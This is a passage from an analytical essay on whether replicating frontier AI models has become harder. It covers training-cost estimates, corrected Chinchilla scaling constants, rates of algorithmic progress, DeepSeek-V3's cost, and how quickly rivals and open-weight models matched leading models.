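| Experienced startup | $2.9 million | $1.4 billion | $8 billion |
| Four people | $8.6 million | $4.2 billion | $13 billion |

The last row is included only for completeness, since investors are unlikely to give $4 billion of computing to four people with two years of experience. The first row allows a fairer comparison. Meta spent about $6 million on compute for the whole OPT-175B project, two years after GPT-3. A leading laboratory that repeated Grok 4's training 16 months after its release would pay 80 to 530 times as much. Replication has therefore become far harder, as measured by the cost of repeating the same computation. A developer that matched Grok 4 with a more efficient method would pay less.

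### How fast the cost of the largest runs has grown

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated what developers had spent on 41 models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023. Each was among the ten models with the most training compute when it came out. Their preferred method charges the final run for the value the hardware loses while it is in use, plus electricity. They assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value a year, because newer chips do more for the same money. As an approximation,

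hardware cost of the run ≈ value of the hardware at the start × years of use × 0.32

The 0.32 is the continuous rate equivalent to losing 28% over a year. At that rate, a $100 million cluster that spends three months training a model would add $8 million to the model's cost. This figure assumes the developer has other work for the cluster afterwards.

By this method, the cost of frontier training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9), or doubled about every nine months. The most expensive run in the data was GPT-4's, at $40 million. As a check, Cottier and colleagues repeated the analysis with cloud rental prices. The costs were about twice as high on average, but they grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. They projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027.

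Chips accounted for 44% of these costs on average, the rest of the servers for 29%, the network connecting them for 17% and energy for 9%. For four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra), Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost, including experiments and research staff. Hardware made up 47–64% of that cost, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. The researchers left out the costs of data-centre buildings and of acquiring training data.

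The staff share is surprisingly large. In 2022 Cottier estimated that an average project spent 16 times as much on compute as on labour. Compute still appears to be the largest cost, but in the new figures hardware cost at most about twice as much as staff, and for Gemini Ultra the two were nearly equal. One reason for the change is that the later study counted employees' equity, which is a large part of their pay. Without it, the staff share drops to about a fifth to a third. The estimates also depend on guesses about how much of their time hundreds of listed contributors spent on each model.

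The two studies also give different costs for GPT-3. In 2022 Cottier put the compute for the whole project at $49 million, while the 2024 paper puts the hardware cost of developing GPT-3 at $4 million. The later figure is lower because it counts only the value the chips lost in use and assumes fewer experiments (a multiplier of 1.2 to 4, where Cottier used 2 to 5). The 2024 paper's figure for GPT-4 is $90 million, so by its method the cost rose about 22-fold in under three years. Comparing that $90 million with Cottier's figure for GPT-3 would make it seem that the cost had less than doubled.

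More recent estimates of the growth rate of costs range from about two to 3.5 times a year. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.5 is the highest. It fits Epoch's other trends, because if compute grows fivefold a year and performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold, costs grow 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4-fold. Cottier and Rahman (2024), in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months*, give a rate equivalent to 2.8-fold a year for the largest models.

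Poleg's *The price of the frontier* gives the slowest growth rate. It tracks the most expensive training run in Epoch's data up to July 2026 and finds that the cost has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, or about doubled each year, which would put the most expensive run at about $400 million. Growth of 2.4-fold a year would have produced about an 18-fold rise. Epoch has cost estimates for only some models, so a costlier run from 2026 may be missing, but the $1 billion run that the 2024 paper projected has not appeared in the public record.

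Costs rise at any of these rates. At current rates of chip improvement, the cost of a frontier run would stop rising only if training compute grew by less than 1.49-fold a year, and Epoch estimates that it grows fivefold. The third premise would therefore hold even if that estimate were far too high, unless growth in training compute has slowed drastically since the last public estimates.

Those who wait will also save less on hardware than Meta did. Faster chips and better utilisation cut Meta's cost by a factor of about 5.6, but at the current rate Epoch estimates, two years of better chips would cut it by a factor of only 2.2. Utilisation cannot exceed 1, so it can't double again if the original developer achieves more than 0.5. Most of any further saving would have to come from better training methods.

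### Why closed weights matter to the argument

If a developer released the weights of a frontier model, high training costs would stop few people from obtaining it. In Cottier's case studies, OpenAI, DeepMind and Google all withheld the weights of their best models, and he expected leading developers to continue doing so.

Leading developers now have much more to protect. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IBTimes UK, compared with $1.2 billion a year earlier. It makes its money mainly by selling access to its models. A competitor that could download the weights could offer the same model for less, because it wouldn't have paid to train it. Rising training costs therefore strengthen the reason to keep weights closed.

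The incentive is weaker for a company that is behind or that earns its money elsewhere. Meta shared OPT-175B with researchers even though it had paid for all of it. A release like that removes most people's reason to train an equivalent model, although training one still costs just as much. The fourth premise is therefore the easiest for a single company to overturn, because publishing a frontier model would be enough, at least for that model.

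### Whether budgets have kept up with the bill

A company with 500 times as much money can pay a bill 500 times as large just as easily, and the leaders' revenue has grown faster than their training costs. Epoch AI (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $2.1 billion at the start of 2024, $6.5 billion a year later, $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion that August. GPT-4's final training run cost about 2% of the two companies' annualised revenue at the start of 2024. The most expensive known run, at about $400 million, would be 0.4% of their revenue in August 2026. Even a secret run five times as expensive would cost only about 2%, the same share as GPT-4's.

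They can also spend money they have not yet earned. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. That is about 40 times the highest estimate above for a leading laboratory, $3.2 billion. In the third quarter of 2026 the company spent $5 billion on short-term compute, and Rijo reports an operating loss of only $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first limit on the growth of frontier compute.

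The price of a single training run is therefore not much of an obstacle for these companies. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI. At August's rate, that would be about $10 billion a year, or less than $2 billion each on average. A training project of $0.5 billion to $3.2 billion would cost the average company between about a third of a year's AI revenue and nearly two years' worth. Companies with other businesses could draw on that income too, but the bet would still be much larger than it is for Anthropic.

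New companies face the steepest increase in cost. AI21 Labs had raised $34.5 million when it announced its GPT-3 equivalent. An experienced startup repeating a run of 5e26 FLOP would need 40 to 230 times that amount for compute alone. It might also have trouble renting the chips. At a utilisation of 0.4, the final run would occupy 300,000 H100s, all of Colossus 1, for about 49 days.

Buying the chips costs much more than using them to train one model. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, 20 times their $40 million estimate for the training run. A new one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI, and takes about two years to build. A company with other uses for the chips can spread this expense over many models and customers, but a company that wants only one replica has to rent computing power.

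### How many organisations could pay then and now

Cottier guessed that at least thousands of companies, and most governments, could afford to replicate GPT-3 at 2022 prices. In 2020 the cost was several times higher, but more than a thousand companies could probably still have paid it. He also used a rule of thumb that a threefold fall in cost allows about ten times as many organisations to pay, because small budgets are much more common than large ones. The rule fails when applied in reverse to rising costs, because it assumes that budgets stay the same, whereas AI companies' budgets have grown enormously. It implies that an 80-fold rise, the smallest in the comparison with Meta above, would cut the number of organisations able to pay by a factor of about 10,000, leaving none.

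A reasonable guess for late 2026 is that a few hundred companies, and perhaps a few dozen governments, could find the $1 billion to $10 billion such a project would require. Many of the companies would have to give up most of a year's profit.

Far fewer also have the chips and the researchers. Epoch AI names five developers at the frontier of AI compute in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). It estimates that OpenAI's data centres had the computing power of about 1.7 million H100s, so a training run that filled Colossus 1 would have used less than a fifth of OpenAI's capacity. Including Microsoft, Amazon and the largest Chinese technology companies, the total is perhaps 10 to 20.

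That is about as many as in GPT-3's day. Eleven developers or partnerships, including OpenAI, had trained a GPT-3-like model by September 2022, and a few others probably could have. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) also suggests a stable number. It projects that each year about seven models will be within a factor of three of the largest model's training compute and about 15 within a factor of ten, with little change up to 2028. These are counts of models, and one developer can train several. The stability also comes partly from the forecast's assumption that developers will divide compute among large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023.

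By these rough estimates, the number of organisations with enough money has fallen perhaps tenfold since GPT-3, while the number that also have the chips and staff has stayed about the same.

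## The case that replication gets easier as costs fall

In 2017, training a program to correctly classify 93% of the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, so the price fell almost fourfold a year. Pilz and colleagues use this example to illustrate that any fixed level of performance tends to get cheaper to reach, because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less computation.

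If language models follow the same trend, anyone who can't afford to match today's best model will eventually be able to. This argument is about matching a model's performance rather than strictly replicating it, since cheaper methods usually involve a different design. In this section, difficulty means the price of reaching a given performance, and how long it takes for a given budget to cover that price.

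### GPT-3's cheapest equal

Cottier's calculation that a developer could match GPT-3 with a third of its compute rests on a scaling law from DeepMind. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, to find the best way to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. An earlier rule recommended that a developer with ten times the compute use 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow in equal proportion. By that standard, GPT-3 and most of its early rivals were much too large for the roughly 300 billion tokens they were trained on.

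To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. It beat Gopher, GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tasks.

Cottier started from their formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

For GPT-3, the parameter term is 0.061 and the data term is 0.251, so the predicted loss is about 2.002 (Cottier gives 2.0025). The data term is about four times the parameter term, so most of GPT-3's avoidable error came from training on too little text.

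Compute is 6 × N × D, so 1% more parameters costs the same as 1% more tokens. The cheapest model with a given loss is therefore the one for which either increase would reduce the loss by the same amount. That happens when

0.34 × (parameter term) = 0.28 × (data term)

To keep GPT-3's loss, the two terms must still add up to 0.312, which makes them 0.141 and 0.171. Solving for N and D gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.18 trillion tokens, and

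6 × 15 billion × 1.18 trillion ≈ 1.06e23 FLOP

Cottier's figures (15 billion parameters, 1.17 trillion tokens and 1.05e23 FLOP) differ only by rounding, so his threefold saving is correct for these constants. He estimated that the final training run would cost $290,000 for a developer with its own chips and $960,000 for one renting at the full price. By his rule of thumb, about ten times as many organisations could pay that. He therefore guessed that about 100 more would build GPT-3-like models by August 2024, then cut this to 20 to allow for scarce talent.

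### What the corrected constants change

The constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper and refitted the formula. They found that DeepMind had rounded the published constants, and that using 0.28 instead of 0.2849 overstates the data term by about 13% for a typical run. DeepMind's fitting program had also stopped before it reached the best values, as the DeepMind researchers later confirmed.

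The table repeats Cottier's calculation with each set of constants.

| | Published, rounded | Published, unrounded | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error that training can't remove | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| Parameter term | 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 | 406.4 ÷ N^0.3392 | 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 |
| Data term | 410.7 ÷ D^0.28 | 410.7 ÷ D^0.2849 | 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658 |
| GPT-3's predicted loss | 2.002 | 1.976 | 2.009 |
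| Parameters of cheapest equal | 15 billion | 20 billion | 41 billion |
| Tokens of cheapest equal | 1.18 trillion | 1.06 trillion | 0.78 trillion |
| Training compute | 1.06e23 | 1.31e23 | 1.92e23 |
| Saving compared with GPT-3 | 3.0 times | 2.4 times | 1.6 times |

The corrected saving is about 1.6-fold, roughly half what Cottier calculated. Under the corrected constants, lack of text accounts for 69% of GPT-3's avoidable error, down from 80% under the published ones, so a developer gains less by training a smaller model on more text.

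The evidence favors the corrected version. It gives a best ratio of about 19 tokens per parameter, close to the 20 that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, whereas their published formula gives nearly 80. The corrected exponents are also almost equal, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio then hardly changes with scale.

The 1.6 figure is still imprecise. The constant 2085 has a standard error of 1293, and GPT-3 has more than ten times as many parameters as the largest model in DeepMind's data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further it extrapolates to larger runs. Cottier also pointed out that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal performance on particular tasks.

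With the corrected compute, his two prices rise to about $530,000 and $1.8 million, and his rule of thumb implies that about three times as many organisations could pay, not ten times as many. The better recipe still saved money for everyone who read the paper, including groups that did none of the research. But it was a single improvement, and the case for easier replication depends on such improvements continuing.

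### How fast better methods reduce the compute needed

Researchers usually express algorithmic progress as the factor by which the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls each year. Published estimates range from about 3 to 60.

The lowest estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text from Wikipedia and newspapers, and fitted a scaling law in which parameters and tokens count for more each year. The compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold each year. Their estimate covers only pretraining.

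Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured performance differently. They combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's LLaMA family, since Meta trained each generation with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six.

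That result depends heavily on k, which Ho and colleagues could estimate from only three generations of four models each. The estimated yearly factor is five for the first generation, four for the second, and 20 for the third, LLaMA 3.1. LLaMA 3.1 has a lower k, so compute seems to explain less of the progress and methods more. The researchers couldn't explain the difference and trusted the LLaMA 3.1 figure less.

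The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks only at models from 2023 to 2025. For each capability level, it fits a line to the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines.

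| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Uncertainty | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 1.8 to 5.3 (95% interval) | pretraining, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 | the most capable models, without distilled ones |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 2 to 200 (80% interval around a forecast of 20) | the cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025, with later training |

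These studies measure somewhat different things. Much recent progress has come from training after pretraining, which the 2024 study leaves out. MIRI's method also tracks whichever developer catches up at the lowest cost, and that developer's model may have learned from a stronger model's outputs. Ho and colleagues removed such models from the data in their 2025 study. MIRI's question is more relevant to how hard it is to match an existing model, because a follower can use any shortcut.

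But MIRI's data are also the weakest, because each line is based on only a few models. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* called the result an overestimate, partly because later models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks. The slower estimates have problems too. The 2024 study assumes that all developers' methods in a given year are equally good, and one critic calculated that the true rate could therefore be as little as a ninth of the study's estimate.

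Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews these studies, and its best guess is that methods become ten times as efficient each year, with an 80% interval from two to 50 times. It also gives a reason to doubt this. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain such a gain. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain came from better training text, which developers now filter heavily and partly generate with other models.

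Another explanation is that some methods help more at larger scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the type of network used in GPT-3, with the older design it replaced. Total progress in methods might amount to only a factor of 20 with 1e16 FLOP of training, but would exceed 20,000 at 1e23 FLOP, close to GPT-3's scale. The larger figure is an extrapolation, since the experiments stopped at about 1e18 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, the switch to the transformer accounts for 72% of the measured gains, and Chinchilla's better balance of model size and training text accounts for most of the rest.

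This weakens the opposing case in one respect. GPT-3 was already a transformer, so the largest of these gains was not available to anyone trying to match it more cheaply. If the study is right, better designs alone could not have reduced the price of GPT-3's performance very quickly after 2022. Most of a rapid reduction would have had to come from better training text.

### What models at GPT-3's level have cost

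Within two and a half years of GPT-3's publication, companies were advertising much lower prices for training a comparable model. In 2022 MosaicML, which sold training services, offered to train a model of GPT-3's quality for less than $500,000. Pilz and colleagues compare this with an outside estimate of at least $4.6 million for renting the computers to train GPT-3 in 2020. MosaicML's figure was a sales claim, but it is close to the $530,000 that the corrected scaling law gives for a developer with its own chips.

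Meta's LLaMA-13B provides better evidence, because researchers could test it themselves. Meta announced it in February 2023 and reported that it beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks with 13 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens. Training took about 7.8e22 FLOP, a quarter of GPT-3's compute, and about 135,000 A100-hours, which would have cost roughly $400,000 at Google Cloud's 2022 price. Under the corrected scaling law, such a model would have a loss of 2.05, slightly worse than GPT-3's 2.01. So the balance between parameters and training text can't fully explain LLaMA-13B's advantage, and better text or model design probably contributed.

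In September 2023, a group of mostly Chinese researchers reported an even lower cost, $100,000, for training FLM-101B. They started with a network of 16 billion parameters and enlarged it twice, to 51 billion and then 101 billion, so most of the training took place while the model was small and cheap to run. They reported performance comparable to GPT-3's, partly on tests of their own. The run used 192 chips for about 22 days, so their cost figure works out to about $1 per chip-hour. At Google Cloud's rate for similar chips, the run would have cost nearly $300,000.

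By 2025 a similar sum bought a much better model. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge. Epoch AI infers from this comparison that methods improved two- to fivefold a year. OpenAI said that a larger version took 2.1 million hours to train on H100 chips and that gpt-oss-20b took almost ten times fewer. At $2 an hour, the smaller model's training run cost a little over $400,000, about a thirtieth of Cottier's figure of $12 million for GPT-3.

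A large fall in price is therefore well established, but the published models don't come close to what the faster estimates of progress imply. If the compute needed for GPT-3's performance had fallen tenfold every year since May 2020, matching it in late 2026 would take about 1e17 FLOP, which would cost about 20 cents. Even a threefold annual fall would put the price at around $500. No developer appears to have shown that it can match GPT-3 for close to either price.

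One likely reason is that methods that work best at large scales lose some of their advantage in smaller training runs. Another is that few people have much reason to look for the cheapest way to match a model from 2020. The published prices are therefore an upper limit on what matching GPT-3 would cost, and the estimated yearly rates are safer to use over two or three years than over six.

### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million covers

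DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that training DeepSeek-V3 had cost $5.576 million and that the model performed comparably to the leading closed models. If a company could match those models for that price, Cottier's claim would be hard to defend.

The figure is 2.788 million hours on NVIDIA's H800 chips multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pretraining took about 96% of the hours. Most of the rest went into teaching the model to handle longer inputs, and only about 5,000 hours went into further training for particular uses.

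DeepSeek said that its cost figure left out earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data. The figure also omits salaries and the cost of developing R1, another DeepSeek model whose outputs the company used in V3's later training. Applying Cottier's multiplier of two to five gives $11 million to $28 million for the whole project's compute, and a developer without DeepSeek's experience should expect to spend near the top of that range.

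The price of the final run is believable, though. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting the parameters in use,

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3e24 FLOP

DeepSeek's $5.6 million training run used ten times GPT-3's training compute and cost less than half of Cottier's estimate for GPT-3's final run. It used about a sixth of the compute usually estimated for GPT-4, which came out 21 months earlier. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 cost $40 million, or roughly $80 million at rental prices, which is the fair comparison with DeepSeek's figure.

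If DeepSeek-V3 was at least as good as the original GPT-4, the compute needed for that performance fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year, and the price by a factor of about 4.5. These rates agree well with the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress combined with Epoch AI's estimate that chips improve 1.49-fold a year. The true rates were probably higher, because the closed models that DeepSeek compared V3 with in late 2024 were better than the original GPT-4.

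The $5.6 million figure is good evidence that a fixed level of performance gets cheaper quickly, but it is not what a newcomer would have to pay for an equivalent model.

### How long a given budget has to wait

Suppose a model costs C to match when it appears and the price then falls by a factor of f each year. After t years it costs C ÷ f^t. A developer with budget B can afford it once that equals B, which happens after

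t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(f)

For a $100 million model and a $5 million budget, C ÷ B is 20. The wait is 2.7 years if the price falls threefold a year and 1.3 years if it falls tenfold. The table gives the wait for the same model with other budgets and rates. The 1.49-fold column shows the wait if chips improve but methods don't, and the 4.5-fold column combines that improvement with a threefold gain from methods.

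| Budget | 1.49-fold a year | 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 4.0 years | 1.5 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |
| $5 million | 7.5 years | 2.7 years | 2.0 years | 1.3 years |
| $500,000 | 13.3 years | 4.8 years | 3.5 years | 2.3 years |

A developer with a tenth of another's budget has to wait only 2.1 years longer to afford the same model if costs fall threefold a year, and one year longer if they fall tenfold. If these rates are right, restricting access to compute delays poorer developers by a few years at most.

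The formula includes only the price. It assumes that the developer gets better methods as soon as someone finds them, has people who can use them, and can rent the chips. Each assumption makes the wait look shorter than it would be for an outsider. However, the wait gets shorter if the developer's budget grows over time.

### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap

In Pilz and colleagues' model, the performance a developer can reach depends on its budget, the price of chips, and its methods. The budget and chip prices determine how many operations the developer can buy, and the methods determine how much performance those operations produce. Cheaper chips and better methods help every developer that can use them.

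"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" describes three hypothetical developers: one that spends heavily to lead the field, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. A model must reach a certain level of performance to gain some new ability. As efficiency improves, the leader reaches that level first, then the company, and eventually the individual (the access effect). But by then the same improvements have taken the leader's models well past that level (the performance effect).

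The capability formula from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a rough idea of how large the leader's advantage is. If two developers have equally good methods, b is the same for both and cancels out. A leader with 20 times as much compute is then ahead by

0.168 × ln(20) ≈ 0.50 units

Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so this lead equals about 11 months of progress, or between eight and 13 months depending on which LLaMA generation the value of k comes from. The lead is shorter than the waits in the table partly because the leader used less compute 11 months earlier. Better methods don't change the lead, because they add the same amount to both developers' scores.

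The assumption of equally good methods favors the follower. Pilz and colleagues note that the largest developers can hire the best researchers and increasingly keep their discoveries to themselves, which would widen the gap.

They also describe a case where followers do catch up. By the early 2000s, programs could identify more than 99% of handwritten digits correctly, so further improvement had little practical value and cheaper systems became nearly as useful as the best. If language models reach such a ceiling on a task, the leader's advantage there will shrink. But a general-purpose model has so many uses that it is unlikely to reach the ceiling on all of them at once.

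A model that can help its user build a weapon is just as dangerous when better models exist, so someone worried about misuse may not care who is in the lead. The access effect brings such a model within reach of more people every year. Pilz and colleagues therefore recommend using the time before a dangerous ability spreads to prepare defences against it.

Defenders of Cottier's claim can accept all this, because while a developer waits for one model to become affordable, the leaders release better ones that cost more. If the cost of frontier training runs grows 2.4-fold a year and prices fall threefold a year, a developer with a fixed budget has to wait ln(2.4) ÷ ln(3), or about 0.8, years longer for each year later that a model is released. The developer with $5 million waits 2.7 years for the $100 million model, but 5.1 years for its successor released three years later, which costs about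 $1.4 billion. Even if prices fall tenfold a year, the wait grows from 1.3 years to 2.4.

The reply is much weaker for developers whose budgets also grow. If a rival always spends a fifth as much as the leader, C ÷ B stays at five, and the wait stays at about 18 months at the threefold rate or eight months at the tenfold rate, however expensive frontier models become.

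## How quickly later leading models were matched, and how

The newest models cost much more to match than GPT-3 did, but they seem to take less time. How much less depends on who is matching them. A rival had a better model than GPT-3 after seven months, but at least 23 months passed before a developer shared the weights of a comparable one.

For later models, both lags measure the time taken to match a model's performance rather than to replicate the model. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders cannot attempt a strict replica and can only compare performance. The broadest comparison is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score. On its scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

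### How long the leaders stayed ahead of their rivals

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and had the highest score for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Epoch AI counts 17 record holders from then until June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest-lasting, OpenAI's reasoning model o1, led for 98 days.

In Epoch AI's more recent table, with scores from September 2026, eight of the 17 changes of leader were from one OpenAI model to another, so the time between changes somewhat understates how long rivals took to catch up. A better measure is the time until a different developer's model scored at least as high. For the 17 record holders from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro, the median works out at 96 days.

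The individual lags vary widely. OpenAI beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after about two weeks, while no rival matched OpenAI's o3 score for seven months. But xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after 12 weeks, a difference far smaller than the margin of error. Some changes of leader are also doubtful. GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June's data but 0.8 points behind in September's.

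Epoch dates each model from its public release, whereas GPT-3's seven-month lag is measured to the date when DeepMind finished Gopher. Measured to public announcements instead, GPT-3's lag was between 14 months (when AI21 Labs announced a similar model) and 19 months (when DeepMind announced Gopher). GPT-4's lag was somewhat shorter, at almost 12 months, and the typical lag since then has been about a quarter of that.

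A short lead shows that a rival was already close, but not how long a developer would need to match the leading model if it started on the day of the release. Meta took 78 days to build OPT-175B with a published design to follow, so a developer that takes the lead after seven weeks must almost certainly have started its model before the previous leader came out.

There were also few rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have held every record since March 2023. DeepSeek's R1 is the only model from outside the three to reach a record holder's score before the other two companies did. It passed OpenAI's o1-mini in January 2025, 130 days after o1-mini's release.

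### When open-weight models caught up

The next table applies the same test to open-weight models, using Epoch's September scores.

| Closed model | Released | Open-weight model that first scored at least as high | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (126.2) | March 2023 | Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (129.0) | July 2024 | 16 |
| o1-preview (135.8) | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | January 2025 | 4 |
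| o1 (142.7) | December 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking (144.8) | July 2025 | 7 |
| o3 (147.1) | April 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 (148.2) | January 2026 | 9 |
| GPT-5 (150.0) | August 2025 | Z.ai's GLM-5.1 (150.9), then Kimi K2.6 (151.0) | April 2026 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (155.1) | December 2025 | Kimi K3 (157.3) | July 2026 | 7 |

All these lags are shorter than GPT-3's, which was 23 months if OPT-175B counts as its equal and 33 months if the first real equal was Meta's LLaMA-13B. But the lags haven't shortened steadily. The shortest in the table is R1's, in early 2025.

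The date when GPT-4 was matched is fairly certain. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks, also finds that no open model matched GPT-4 for more than a year and that the Llama model was the first to do so. The main uncertainty is GPT-4's score, which has a 90% interval of 121 to 130. OpenAI also updated the model in June 2023, and the updated version scores only 121.9. Meta's smaller Llama 3-70B passed that score in April 2024, ten months after the update.

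The date when o1 was matched depends much more on whose tests one trusts. DeepSeek released R1 only 34 days after the full version of o1 and reported comparable results on mathematics, programming and reasoning. On Epoch's broader index, R1 scored three points lower than o1, and the two models' 90% intervals do not quite overlap. An updated R1 came within a point of o1 in May 2025, and Qwen3-235B-Thinking passed it in July. The lag was one month by DeepSeek's account, five months if a statistical tie counts as a match, and seven if the open model has to score higher.

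### The average gap

Epoch AI has also measured the average gap, using a more lenient test. In October 2025, it reported that the best open-weight models had been three months behind on average since January 2023. Its follow-up found an average gap of four months for the period from 1 January to 28 May 2026, and a difference of eight points (90% interval 7 to 11).

For each day of that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap is the time since that date. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. An open model could therefore pass even if it was probably worse. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the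 higher central score, the average gap rose to six months.

Even six months is less than most of the lags in the table, because Epoch measures from a later date. On 1 May 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, at 151.0. The record first exceeded that score on 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.1, so the open models were about five and a half months behind. But GPT-5, which K2.6 had just passed, was almost nine months old. The shorter figure shows how out of date the best downloadable model is, while the longer one shows how long a new closed model might go without an open equal.

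Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can break into computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) estimates that leading open models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as one from five months earlier.

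AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model even when it was new. AISI gives the network attacks less weight because it has few such tests. It also warns that the narrower gap may not last, since two closed models from April 2026 were unusually large advances.

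Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release its weights by 27 July. The record score had passed K3's on 5 March, so by Epoch's method, using central scores, the gap to the planned release date was a little under five months. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz looked at the model more broadly and estimated a similar gap of at least four months, and more likely six.

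These measurements of the gap are fairly similar in size, but they differ on whether it is growing or shrinking. Epoch's average rose from three months to four, while AISI's range for cyber tasks fell. Since the two cover different periods and abilities, the safest conclusion is that open-weight models have stayed roughly four to eight months behind since 2025.

### Who caught up, and with what resources

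A short lag could mean that many organisations can match a leading model or that a few rich ones can do it quickly. The next table lists every developer other than OpenAI that had matched or beaten GPT-5's score of 150 by September 2026.

| Developer | First model to score 150 or more | Months after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 |
| xAI | Grok 4.20 | 6 |
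| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 8 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 8 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 9 |
| Thinking Machines | Inkling-Small | 11 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Flash (July version) | 12 |

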